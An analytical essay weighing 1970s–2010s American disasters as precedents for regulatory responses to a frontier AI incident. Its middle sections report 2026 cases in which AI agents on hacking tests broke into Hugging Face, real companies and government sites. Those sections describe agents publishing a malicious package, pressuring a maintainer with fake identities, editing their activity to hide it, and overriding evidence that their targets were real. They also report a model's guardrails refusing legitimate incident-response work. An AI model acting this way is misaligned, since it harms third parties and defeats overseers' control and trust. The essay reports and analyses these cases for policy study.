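# Where Three Mile Island, 9/11 and Deepwater Horizon Mislead as Precedents for a Frontier AI Incident

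## The three disasters and what was built after them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few firms that build them. A frontier AI incident is an event in which such a model causes, contributes to or nearly causes serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because its operators lose control of it. People who forecast how governments would respond to a grave incident usually reason from disasters in other fields. They often cite three American cases: the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 (9/11) and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. These cases are attractive as precedents because the United States created or rebuilt the public bodies that oversee the risk after each one.

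The three disasters are less alike than writers often imply when they cite them together. In each case, a domain regulator, meaning a public body with legal power to set and enforce safety rules for one technology or industry, was already operating when the disaster happened. Much of what followed consisted of existing offices under new management or new names.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators of the Unit 2 reactor near Middletown, Pennsylvania, stopped working. The reactor shut itself down. Pressure rose in the cooling system, and a relief valve opened to reduce it but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, so the operators believed it had closed, while cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. Over 100 alarms went off in the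 first few minutes. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted.

*The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, found that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But the commission, known as the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, Dartmouth College president John Kemeny, traced their mistake to poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room, and blamed the utility, its suppliers and the federal regulator for those problems. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor's steam system, had described the same operator error in another accident and urged the firm to send out clear instructions, but nobody did.

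No one died at Three Mile Island. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* puts the average dose among the roughly 2 million people nearby at about 1 millirem, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray. The Kemeny Commission found that the most serious health effect was severe but short-lived mental stress, and that officials had made it worse. Some wrongly recommended an immediate evacuation on the Friday after the accident, and others spent the weekend fearing a hydrogen explosion that could not happen. The governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. About 140,000 people left voluntarily, according to The Option Space, an AI governance newsletter that treats the accident as a precedent for AI. The commission estimated the accident's cost at $1 billion to $2 billion or more, most of it for replacement electricity.

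The regulator was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), then four years old. Congress had split it off from the Atomic Energy Commission to separate the people who regulated nuclear power from those who promoted it. The Kemeny Commission saw signs that the NRC was still inclined to promote nuclear power and had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

President Jimmy Carter had appointed the commission two weeks after the accident. Its 12 members took more than 150 formal depositions and reported on 30 October 1979. The *Commission Recommendations* called for abolishing the five-member body at the head of the NRC and putting a single administrator from outside in charge of a new agency within the executive branch. In his remarks on the *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island*, Carter (1979) said that he agreed with the commission's recommendations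 in letter and spirit, but announced that he would keep the five commissioners and strengthen the chairman's role. He also backed the NRC's pause in issuing new licences, but for no more than six months, because the country could not give up nuclear power while it depended so heavily on imported oil.

Carter sent the reform plan to Congress on 27 March 1980, one day before the first anniversary of the accident. The plan, printed in the U.S. Code (1980) with his message to Congress, made the chairman the NRC's principal executive officer, with power to act alone in an emergency. The five commissioners together kept control of policy, rulemaking and the judging of individual cases. Carter acknowledged in his message that the legal change was modest, since the plan abolished no statutory function and existing ones would be "consolidated or reassigned".

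After Three Mile Island, Carter also gave the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) the lead in emergencies outside plant sites. FEMA had opened four days after the accident, but under a plan Carter sent to Congress in 1978, so the accident did not prompt its creation. An advisory Nuclear Safety Oversight Committee followed in March 1980. By December 1979 the utilities had set up their own body to police standards, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The NRC also lists many changes in its own practice, including new operator training, regular emergency drills and the expansion of a resident inspector programme dating from 1977 to put at least two inspectors at every plant.

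The Three Mile Island accident strongly accelerated changes that were already under way. *Examples of Warning Signs* (AI Impacts, 2023), a catalogue of events that raised alarm about a technology, notes that the nuclear industry's decline had also begun before the meltdown, when safety rules were tightening and utilities had cancelled many planned reactors.

### The attacks of 11 September 2001

On the morning of 11 September 2001, 19 men from al-Qaeda, an Islamist terrorist organisation based in Afghanistan, hijacked four airliners. They flew two of them into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon. The fourth crashed in a Pennsylvania field after its passengers fought back. Nearly 3,000 people died, more than 2,600 of them at the World Trade Center.

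The bipartisan 9/11 Commission's 2004 report described failures in both aviation security and the intelligence agencies. The hijackers had evidently studied the airport checkpoints, and all 19 got through with small knives, box cutters and pepper spray. Neither crew training nor cockpit doors were designed for hijackers who meant to die. In late August 2001, intelligence officials realised that two known al-Qaeda operatives had entered the country. A suspicious flight student was already under arrest in Minnesota. Nobody working on these leads connected them with the many warnings that summer about a large attack.

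Before the 9/11 attacks, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a legal duty to set and enforce aviation security rules, as staff of the 9/11 Commission (2004) explained at a hearing that January. The airlines, however, had the main responsibility for screening passengers and bags, according to Garvey, who headed the FAA at the time of the attacks. But nobody was in charge of domestic security as a whole. The Department of Homeland Security, in its documentary history, counts more than 40 federal agencies involved in the work and an estimated 2,000 separate budget lines to fund it.

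President George W. Bush first took a small step, creating an Office of Homeland Security inside the White House on 8 October 2001, 27 days after the attacks. The first new agency created by statute came on 19 November, 69 days after the attacks, when Bush signed the law that set up the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) within the Department of Transportation, according to the TSA's *Aviation and Transportation Security Act* page. Federal employees took over the checkpoints from the airlines' contractors. The TSA's *How We Began* calls this the largest civilian undertaking in the history of the US government. The agency may be overstating its own origins, but the change did expand what the government did and put a new workforce at every commercial airport.

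The Department of Homeland Security took longer, and Bush did not want it at first. Critics in Congress pointed out that the White House office had no authority over the budgets of the agencies it was supposed to coordinate, and that some of them resisted it (Council on Foreign Relations, *Department of Homeland Security*). Bush proposed a full department in June 2002. The House approved it by 295 votes to 132 and the Senate by 90 to 9, and Bush signed the act on 25 November 2002. The department opened on 24 January 2003, and most of its 22 agencies joined on 1 March. *Department Celebrates Five Years*, published by the department, describes this as the largest reorganisation of the federal government since 1947.

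The design of the Department of Homeland Security predated the 9/11 attacks. In February 2001 the Hart-Rudman Commission, a federal panel on national security, recommended a National Homeland Security Agency, and the next month Representative Mac Thornberry introduced a House bill to create one. The bill got hearings but went no further. The same thing happened to a similar bill that Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced one month after the attacks. The proposal needed the president's support as well as the shock of the attacks.

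The last piece was a Director of National Intelligence to coordinate the spy agencies, a job the head of the CIA had been doing while also running the CIA. The idea dates to a 1955 study for Congress, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *History*. The 9/11 Commission revived it in July 2004, Bush signed the law on 17 December, and the office began work on 22 April 2005, more than three and a half years after the attacks. The director got more authority over the other agencies than the CIA chief had held. Whether it was enough to carry out the reform was still in dispute in 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Director of National Intelligence Statutory Authorities*.

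### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On 20 April 2010 gas surged up an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico, about 50 miles off Louisiana, and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that the oil company BP had leased from Transocean. Eleven workers died, and the rig sank two days later. The cement at the bottom of the well had failed to hold back the oil and gas. The crew had misread a pressure test that should have warned them, and the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed designed to seal a runaway well, failed. Oil poured into the Gulf until 15 July. The government estimated the leak at about 4.9 million barrels, the largest offshore spill in American history.

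The Minerals Management Service, a bureau of the Interior Department since 1982, oversaw offshore drilling. It sold the right to drill, collected the government's royalties, and inspected the rigs for safety. Drilling rights and royalties brought in billions of dollars a year, and safety inspections interfered with both. The bureau's reputation was poor even before the spill. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that staff in its royalty programme had accepted gifts from oil companies.

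On 19 May 2010, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the bureau divided into three parts. On 18 June, 59 days after the explosion, he renamed it the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement, but the organisation and its staff stayed the same. He also halted deepwater drilling for some months and brought in stricter rules on well design and blowout preventers. Royalty collection moved to a separate office on 1 October 2010. Exactly a year later, Salazar split the rest into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handles leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which handles safety.

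In January 2011 a presidential commission had recommended an independent safety agency within the Interior Department, whose head would serve a fixed term designed to outlast a change of president. Salazar's safety bureau had no such protection. He made all his changes by departmental order, and Congress passed no law to establish either bureau.

### New bodies and old ones under new names

| | Three Mile Island (1979) | 11 September 2001 | Deepwater Horizon (2010) |
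|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer beforehand | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Federal Aviation Administration for aviation security; more than 40 agencies for domestic security | Minerals Management Service |
| Deaths | None | Nearly 3,000 | 11 |
| Time to the first new body | About nine months (the industry's institute); almost a year for a public one, with advisory powers only | 27 days (White House office); 69 days (TSA) | 59 days for the new name; 17 months for a separate safety bureau |
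| New | Oversight committee, industry institute, wider use of resident inspectors | Federal airport screeners, Director of National Intelligence | Separation of safety from leasing and revenue, stricter drilling rules |
| Only rearranged | Powers within the NRC, from five commissioners towards the chairman | 22 agencies, most of them long-established, under one department | Staff and duties of the old bureau |

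The row on timing misleads people most. Deepwater Horizon produced "a new agency within two months" only if renaming an existing agency counts. By a stricter standard (a body that does something no public body did before), the TSA clearly qualifies, while the closest thing to a new regulator after Three Mile Island was private. A forecaster who says that disasters produce regulators quickly should say which of these rows the claim comes from.

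Deaths also seem a poor guide to the size of the response, though three cases are far too few to establish a pattern. Three Mile Island killed nobody and led to a long overhaul of how the country regulates reactors, while Deepwater Horizon killed 11 people and led to a reorganization within the Interior Department.

### How to test a precedent

The best-known advice on using history in this way comes from Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught a course on the subject to officials at Harvard. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), they recommend first writing down what is known, unclear and presumed about the present, and only then listing how a past case resembles it and how it differs. The exercise is meant to slow down people who are already convinced by a single vivid resemblance. One of the book's examples is the swine flu scare of 1976, when American officials, with the deadly influenza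 of 1918 in mind, launched a national vaccination campaign against a pandemic that never came.

The lists are a beginning. Any two events differ in countless ways, and a critic can always make the second list longer than the first. What matters is whether a difference touches the thing that made the old case turn out as it did. That takes three steps:

1. State exactly which outcome the precedent is supposed to predict. "A new regulator", "a stricter regulator" and "a public that turns against the technology" are separate predictions, and a case may support one of them and not the others.
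2. Name the feature of the old case that produced that outcome.
3. Ask whether the new case has that feature, or has something else that would do the same job.

If the new case has neither, the difference is a disanalogy, and the conclusion the forecaster drew from the likeness no longer follows. Otherwise, the forecaster can ignore the difference, however striking it looks.

The second step is the hard one because it is a claim about cause, and history ran only once. Two partial checks are possible. First, a disaster cannot have produced a plan that predates it. This rules out Three Mile Island as the source of the plan that created FEMA, and 9/11 as the source of the Department of Homeland Security's basic design, though not of the decision to build it. Second, if a similar outcome followed another disaster that lacked the feature, the feature was not necessary, at least for that kind of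 outcome. Neither check can show that a feature was sufficient. Often several causes had to come together, as the fate of Lieberman's bill suggests.

A nuclear plant can release radiation and an AI model cannot. A sceptic might say that Three Mile Island therefore tells us nothing about AI, which raises the question of whether this difference is a disanalogy.

An AI incident's lack of radiation seems irrelevant if the outcome being compared is reform of the regulator. Radiation from Three Mile Island did almost no physical harm, so physical harm cannot have driven the reform that followed. One projection reported by the Kemeny Commission was 0.7 extra cancer deaths among some 2 million people, about 325,000 of whom would eventually die of cancer anyway. That means there was roughly an even chance of no extra deaths. The commission criticised the NRC for other things: commissioners who were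 unsure of their own roles, safety questions that staff raised and never settled, and a habit of treating compliance with the rules as if it were safety. The same criticisms could be made of an agency that oversaw chemical plants or dams. Reorganisation also followed the attacks of 2001 and the Deepwater Horizon spill, neither of which involved radiation.

Fear of radiation contributed to the public alarm over Three Mile Island, which led 140,000 people to leave and caused a lasting loss of trust in the industry. The commission traced that fear to the atomic bombs of 1945 and added that people cannot see, hear or smell radiation. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days before the accident. For several days, the officials in charge could not say how bad the accident was.

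So the forecaster has to look for whatever would play that part in an AI incident. If a firm lost control of a model and could not say for a week what the model had done or whether copies were still running, people would face an invisible danger and confused officials, much as they did in Pennsylvania, and the absence of radiation would matter little. If instead a model helped a criminal steal some data, and investigators explained the whole thing within a day, the comparison would fail for this outcome, as the sceptic claims, but because the incident lacked dread and prolonged uncertainty, not because it lacked radiation.

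## What a frontier AI incident looks like

The runaway model and the data thief call for different precedents, so it is worth keeping four kinds of incident apart.

A developer accident happens inside an organisation that builds or tests a model, because people there make a mistake. It resembles Three Mile Island, where the operators made a small fault worse.

Misuse means an outsider deliberately using a model to do harm, for example by writing malicious software or planning an attack. It resembles 9/11, when the hijackers took a working technology that others had built for ordinary purposes and used it against civilians.

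In a loss-of-control incident, an AI system takes harmful actions that its operators did not ask for and cannot quickly stop. This resembles Deepwater Horizon's runaway well.

Slow harm has no single event at its centre. A chatbot might give slightly wrong medical advice to millions of people, or a coding tool might put the same weakness into thousands of programs, and nobody would notice until the damage had added up. The three disasters each had a date and a place, so asbestos and leaded petrol are closer precedents for this kind of harm.

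These kinds of incident can overlap. A developer accident can also become a loss of control when people leave a gap by mistake and the model then does something harmful that nobody told it to do. Most of the best-known incidents of 2026 fall somewhere between the two. They began in training or testing and involved AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own by running software and using the web. The agents reached outside systems either by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw or through internet connections that people had left open, by mistake or on purpose.

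### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

From 9 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI models under test attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts more than a million AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, and they looked for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, and another was a more capable prototype that OpenAI had no plans to release.

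The agents took about 17,600 actions in the attack. Most failed, but the rest got them into Hugging Face's own production systems, which OpenAI called a "platform-level compromise." OpenAI also counted break-ins to four accounts on four publicly available services. The agents used an unsecured page belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, as a base for the main attack, though Modal's own infrastructure was sound.

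The agents do not seem to have set out to destroy anything. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, noted that the agents sent every destructive command to its cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. The harm therefore lay mainly in the intrusion and the work of responding to it. Hugging Face's staff first turned to Anthropic's models for help, but safety guardrails made the models refuse much of the work, so the team switched to an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

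Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI named its own models as the cause. An OpenAI spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" (Fortune, 2026). But on 4 August OpenAI reported two more incidents, in one of which a model had broken into a real website (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*).

### Anthropic's four intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test logs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs, six of which led to intrusions into three outside organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a piece of information hidden there. The instructions wrongly stated that the models had no internet access.

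The damage differed from case to case:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share a name with its fictional target. Over four runs it obtained login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considered this the most serious impact of the three. The model's written reasoning eventually identified the company as real in all four runs, and none of them stopped for that reason.
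- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

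Anthropic later found a fourth incident in logs the search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate is low but less reassuring than it seems, because a firm that tests on this scale will see such events quite regularly. The rate also doesn't indicate how bad the next one will be.

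### The British test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported its own case in August. It had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, giving them internet access and switching off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions from 10 of the runs that went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

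In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, made up several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

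AISI found that no real-world harm resulted. But it said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant, with no technical barrier in place that would reliably stop a more capable agent. This makes the British case a near miss, probably the clearest of the year.

### Government websites

The incidents in which governments were victims became public in September, although some had happened earlier. On 24 September, Australian time, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press report, dates the break-in to 18 July. That looks like an error, since TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports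 that Albanese gave the date as 18 June, and other outlets also put it in June.

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent opened non-public files as well as public ones. The portal holds aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government found no sign that the agent had reached anyone's personal information. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the material as "not particularly sensitive". The government still closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems.

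The incident also affected two state bodies, the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and the Victorian Department of Health (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026). On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee. Kwon said the company's models had entered government websites "in ways they were not directed to" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026).

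Some headlines went much further than this, such as YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026). By early October, though, the only government break-ins that OpenAI or a government had confirmed were at Australian bodies. In the United States, Smalley and Greig describe a failed attempt on the Department of Education's website and the copying of public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission. Elsewhere, the reports concern scanning, which means sending a site automated requests, sometimes to test it for weaknesses. OpenAI's agents allegedly scanned a United Nations data hub more than 16,000 times in three months (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found about 30,000 scans that appeared to come from agents, and an early target was Thailand's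 narcotics control board. YAC News itself reports that none of the intrusion attempts Transluce identified seems to have worked.

In the widest count, the digital forensics firm Asymmetric Security found that OpenAI agents had taken data from 55 websites between March and September, including those of the FBI's crime data explorer and the Mayo Clinic hospital group. Most of the data was public (Smalley, 2026, *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*). The only sign of harm to individuals came from OpenAI, which disclosed that agents had put material on outside websites without instructions to do so, including more than 50 images of or from users (InternetUA, 2026, *OpenAI повідомила уряди про злами, які здійснили її ШІ-агенти*, relaying the Financial Times).

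The damage in these cases was small, both in itself and compared with the fuss. It is more worrying that OpenAI's agents went after government sites without being told to attack anything. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its own incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. But *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Transluce's findings that OpenAI's agents probed sites for weaknesses during routine work, such as looking up public spending on medicines. Those were another company's models, so Anthropic may still be right about Claude, but its claim looks weak as a general reassurance about frontier agents.

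The scanning also partly resembles slow harm, because each request was trivial and the pattern showed only when somebody put months of them together.

### Too capable, or carelessly contained?

People who agree on most of these facts disagree about what went wrong, and the disagreement started with Hugging Face. On one reading, the models were too capable for the precautions around them. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls this the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system designing and successfully carrying out such an attack, and complains that few people seem ready to face the implications. (Its author discloses a fiancé who works at Anthropic.) Some who read it this way were delighted, such as Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who called the attack's autonomy "quite mind-blowing". Others were alarmed. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns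 against extinction risk from AI, renewed calls for an international ban on developing superintelligent AI.

The law professor Kate Klonick describes both camps and joins neither in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026). Klonick argues that OpenAI switched off its own safeguards for the test, set up the containment badly and exposed another company to harm. The security specialist Dan Guido, whom Klonick quotes, called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Klonick adds that OpenAI's account, in which the models were so good that they got out, also advertises the models, and that critics who repeat it as a warning help spread the advertisement. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this criti-hype. How the story is told matters for law because a legislator who fears a runaway machine will want an off switch, while one who sees a firm cutting corners will want audits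 and liability.

Some commentators went further and suspected a publicity stunt, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes. Klonick explicitly does not, and little public evidence supports the idea. The company also apologised to a foreign parliament, which firms do not usually do for publicity.

The strongest evidence that carelessness explains these incidents comes from Anthropic's cases. The models used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, against systems they should never have been able to reach, which can be explained without runaway capability. Anthropic initially reached a similar conclusion, judging the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend). The company still believes they would not have happened if the test environments had been properly sealed.

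But Anthropic changed its explanation of the models' behavior. Its first account had relied on their written reasoning, which kept describing the real internet as part of a simulation. In the later study, researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it usually continued unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to "biased reasoning", a tendency to explain away signs that the targets were real, and partly to recklessness in pursuit of the task. Even the research model that stopped on its own may have done so by chance, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

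AISI's figures also suggest that loose containment was not the only cause. All seven models had the same open internet access, but Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models did not overstep in any of their 44 combined runs. This evidence is rough, because most of the actions came from one connected line of activity, some agents picked up what earlier ones had left behind, and in a number of runs faulty instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. Still, a gap that wide is hard to attribute to the network settings.

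Careless containment, then, explains how the agents could reach strangers' systems but not why they attacked them. Capability doesn't fully explain the attacks either. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to do harm to finish a task, and a model with fairly modest hacking skills could be just as willing. Skill mattered more at Hugging Face, where the models found a previously unknown flaw. Even there, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that models now have so many abilities that people can lose track of one. His remark could support blaming either capability or carelessness.

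A forecaster's choice of precedent depends partly on this dispute. If Klonick is right, the Hugging Face breach was an industrial accident at a firm with poor controls, and Three Mile Island and Deepwater Horizon are natural precedents. If the models' own behaviour was a large part of the cause, those accidents are less comparable, because reactors and oil wells don't search for another way out when the usual one is blocked.

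### What has not happened

No deaths or injuries have been reported in any of these incidents. Fortune (2026) treated the Hugging Face breach as a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger danger believable, and that label seems to roughly fit its scale. The outsiders involved were the victims, and none of the cases was misuse, the kind of incident that resembles 9/11.

No one has publicly traced an attack on the scale of 9/11 to a frontier model. (Armed forces already use AI to help choose targets in war, but who answers for civilian deaths there is a separate argument.) The usual scenarios are a group that releases a pathogen it could not have made without a model's help, or a hack that takes down hospitals or a power grid. These may well be worth planning for, but a forecaster who reasons from 9/11 is comparing a real attack with an imagined one. Comparisons with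 Three Mile Island and Deepwater Horizon can at least start from something that has already happened with AI.

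## The view that disaster brings a regulator

Kahn and Forlini reported in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) that some AI security experts had long expected governments to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", and asked whether the Hugging Face attack was one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told them that the attack might not bring regulation on its own, but that it was one of several recent alarms and the trend was clear.

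The view that disaster brings a regulator is a forecast that if a frontier AI incident is bad enough, the United States will create or rebuild a public body with power over the technology. Three examples would be thin support for that forecast, and the better case for it rests on an explanation of why disasters move governments to act.

### Windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon developed the best-known account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing people who worked on American health and transport policy. Kingdon thought three things develop more or less independently. Officials come to see some condition as a problem. Specialists draft and refine solutions, often for years and with no particular crisis in mind. Politics shifts with elections, changes of mood and new people in office. A policy window opens when a problem, a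 workable solution and favourable politics coincide, and it closes quickly. The people who get policies adopted are usually those who already had a proposal and were waiting for a problem to attach it to. The proposal has to come early because attention tends to move to something else before anyone can work out a solution from scratch (Cairney and Zahariadis 2016).

The Department of Homeland Security fits this account very closely. The Hart-Rudman commission's design was ready and the 9/11 attacks supplied the problem, but the political conditions were right only once President Bush dropped his opposition to the department.

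Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* takes up the part of the theory that concerns disasters, comparing the political aftermath of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland calls such shocks focusing events. A potential focusing event must be rare and harmful, affect a particular community, and become known to officials and the public at the same time. The news media report it heavily, and somebody argues that it proves a policy has failed and that their own remedy would have prevented it.

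Pictures of a disaster matter a good deal to whether regulation follows. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, television showed oiled wildlife in the Alaskan wilderness, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. Birkland suspects that the same spill in an industrial harbour would have shocked people less.

This helps defenders of the precedents because it gives a mechanism that does not depend on reactors, aeroplanes or oil. But Birkland is more cautious than many who borrow the idea. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference paper, Birkland (2019) writes that an event may break a deadlock, speed up an existing trend, or change nothing. No one can tell how much an event focused attention until its effects are visible, and he has used a two-year period to look for them. Birkland (2009) describes the pressure after a mass-casualty disaster as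 pressure to "do something", which leaves open whether officials do anything useful.

### What Three Mile Island did to nuclear power

Three Mile Island is the defenders' best example, because nobody died and the public still turned against nuclear power. According to *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), a commentary from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, more than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, but nearly two-thirds opposed expansion by 1984. The commentary also cites a statistical analysis that associates the accident with a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide. No new plant began construction in the United States for decades. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) conclude that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet and held back innovation in nuclear physics. They estimate that nuclear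 power could otherwise have replaced enough fossil fuel to avoid 2.3 million premature deaths.

That last figure holds only if the reactors would otherwise have been built, which other researchers doubt. Forty per cent of US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 happened before the accident (Hultman and Koomey, 2013), and the industry was already struggling with costs and competition. Koomey, in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, complains that people keep repeating the simpler story that the accident caused the industry's decline. The polling is weak evidence too, because the two figures are about a decade apart and can't show how much of the change came after March 1979.

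The Three Mile Island accident seems to have turned a slowdown in new reactors into a stop and made nuclear power much harder to defend. *After Three Mile Island*, in The Nation, says that in the 1990s a Republican Congress attacked the tighter regulation that had followed the accident. The lack of new reactors shows that an industry can stall, but it isn't evidence that a disaster brings a new regulator.

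### Three ways of applying it to AI

The boldest application of this view to AI is *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI risk and rationality. It replies to people who think governments would shrug off an AI disaster as they did COVID-19. The writer argues that a pandemic has no villain, whereas a reactor accident gives the public, the press and politicians a company and an industry to blame. An AI laboratory that had caused millions of deaths would be even easier to blame, since the large technology firms are already unpopular. The writer expects a response like the one to 9/11, including the mistakes: a new security bureaucracy, a war in the wrong country, and rules so heavy that starting a similar laboratory would barely be worth the trouble.

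The argument about blame is good, and Birkland's work supports it, but the size of the disaster is a problem for it. One commenter agreed that a large catastrophe would bring strong regulation but thought that a small one would not, and that small ones were more likely. The obvious reply is the post's own example of Three Mile Island, whose physical effects were small. But that example has the weakness Hultman and Koomey identified, since the writer treats the accident as the reason new plants became uneconomic. When pressed on the comparison with COVID-19, the writer conceded that several factors were at work.

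CNAS uses the same history to warn people who want AI to succeed. It argues that a single large disaster in cybersecurity, infrastructure or biotechnology could destroy public trust, stall American innovation and let other countries take the lead, so Washington should prevent one instead of cutting its own capacity to assess AI. CNAS is predicting a backlash, but a backlash would not necessarily produce a competent regulator, and the nuclear case gives little reason to expect one.

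Bhardwaj draws a more modest lesson in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion article of October 2026. He describes the AI firms as hostages of one another, because one reckless company can push the others to follow it and one disaster could discredit them all. He wants them to police themselves, as the nuclear industry did when it faced a similar problem, before the courts and the public force them to. The nuclear industry set up its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations quickly, but only after the accident at Three Mile Island and with a public regulator already in place behind it. By July 2026 White House officials were reviewing a proposal for an AI self-regulatory body modelled on the one through which American brokerage firms police themselves, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn and Forlini cite.

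### Congress after July 2026

The Hugging Face attack was a partial test of these forecasts. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI named its models as the attackers, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in an emergency such as a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) lists fines of up to $2 million a day for having no switch and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. The Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the Director of National Intelligence first, according to Lieu's office in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill would therefore rely on two offices created in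 response to 9/11 and would not create a new agency.

On the same day, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. The text came from the Great American AI Act, a draft they had released in June, so the attack can't have given them the idea, though it may have hurried them. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) had already called that draft the best chance yet of significant federal action, while noting opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, remarks on how quickly the draft became a bill, in only seven weeks. The FRONTIER Act called for independent audits, risk-management frameworks and incident reports from the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national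 rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The change of mood in Washington also began before the attack. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates it to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking ability alarmed officials who had been dismissing such risks for months. In early June President Donald Trump signed an order inviting firms to give the government access to new models 30 days before release, but the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Later that week the Commerce Department put temporary export controls on two Anthropic models. The government took these steps before any disaster, in response to a demonstration of what a model could do. Kingdon's theory allows for this, but the three precedents do not illustrate it.

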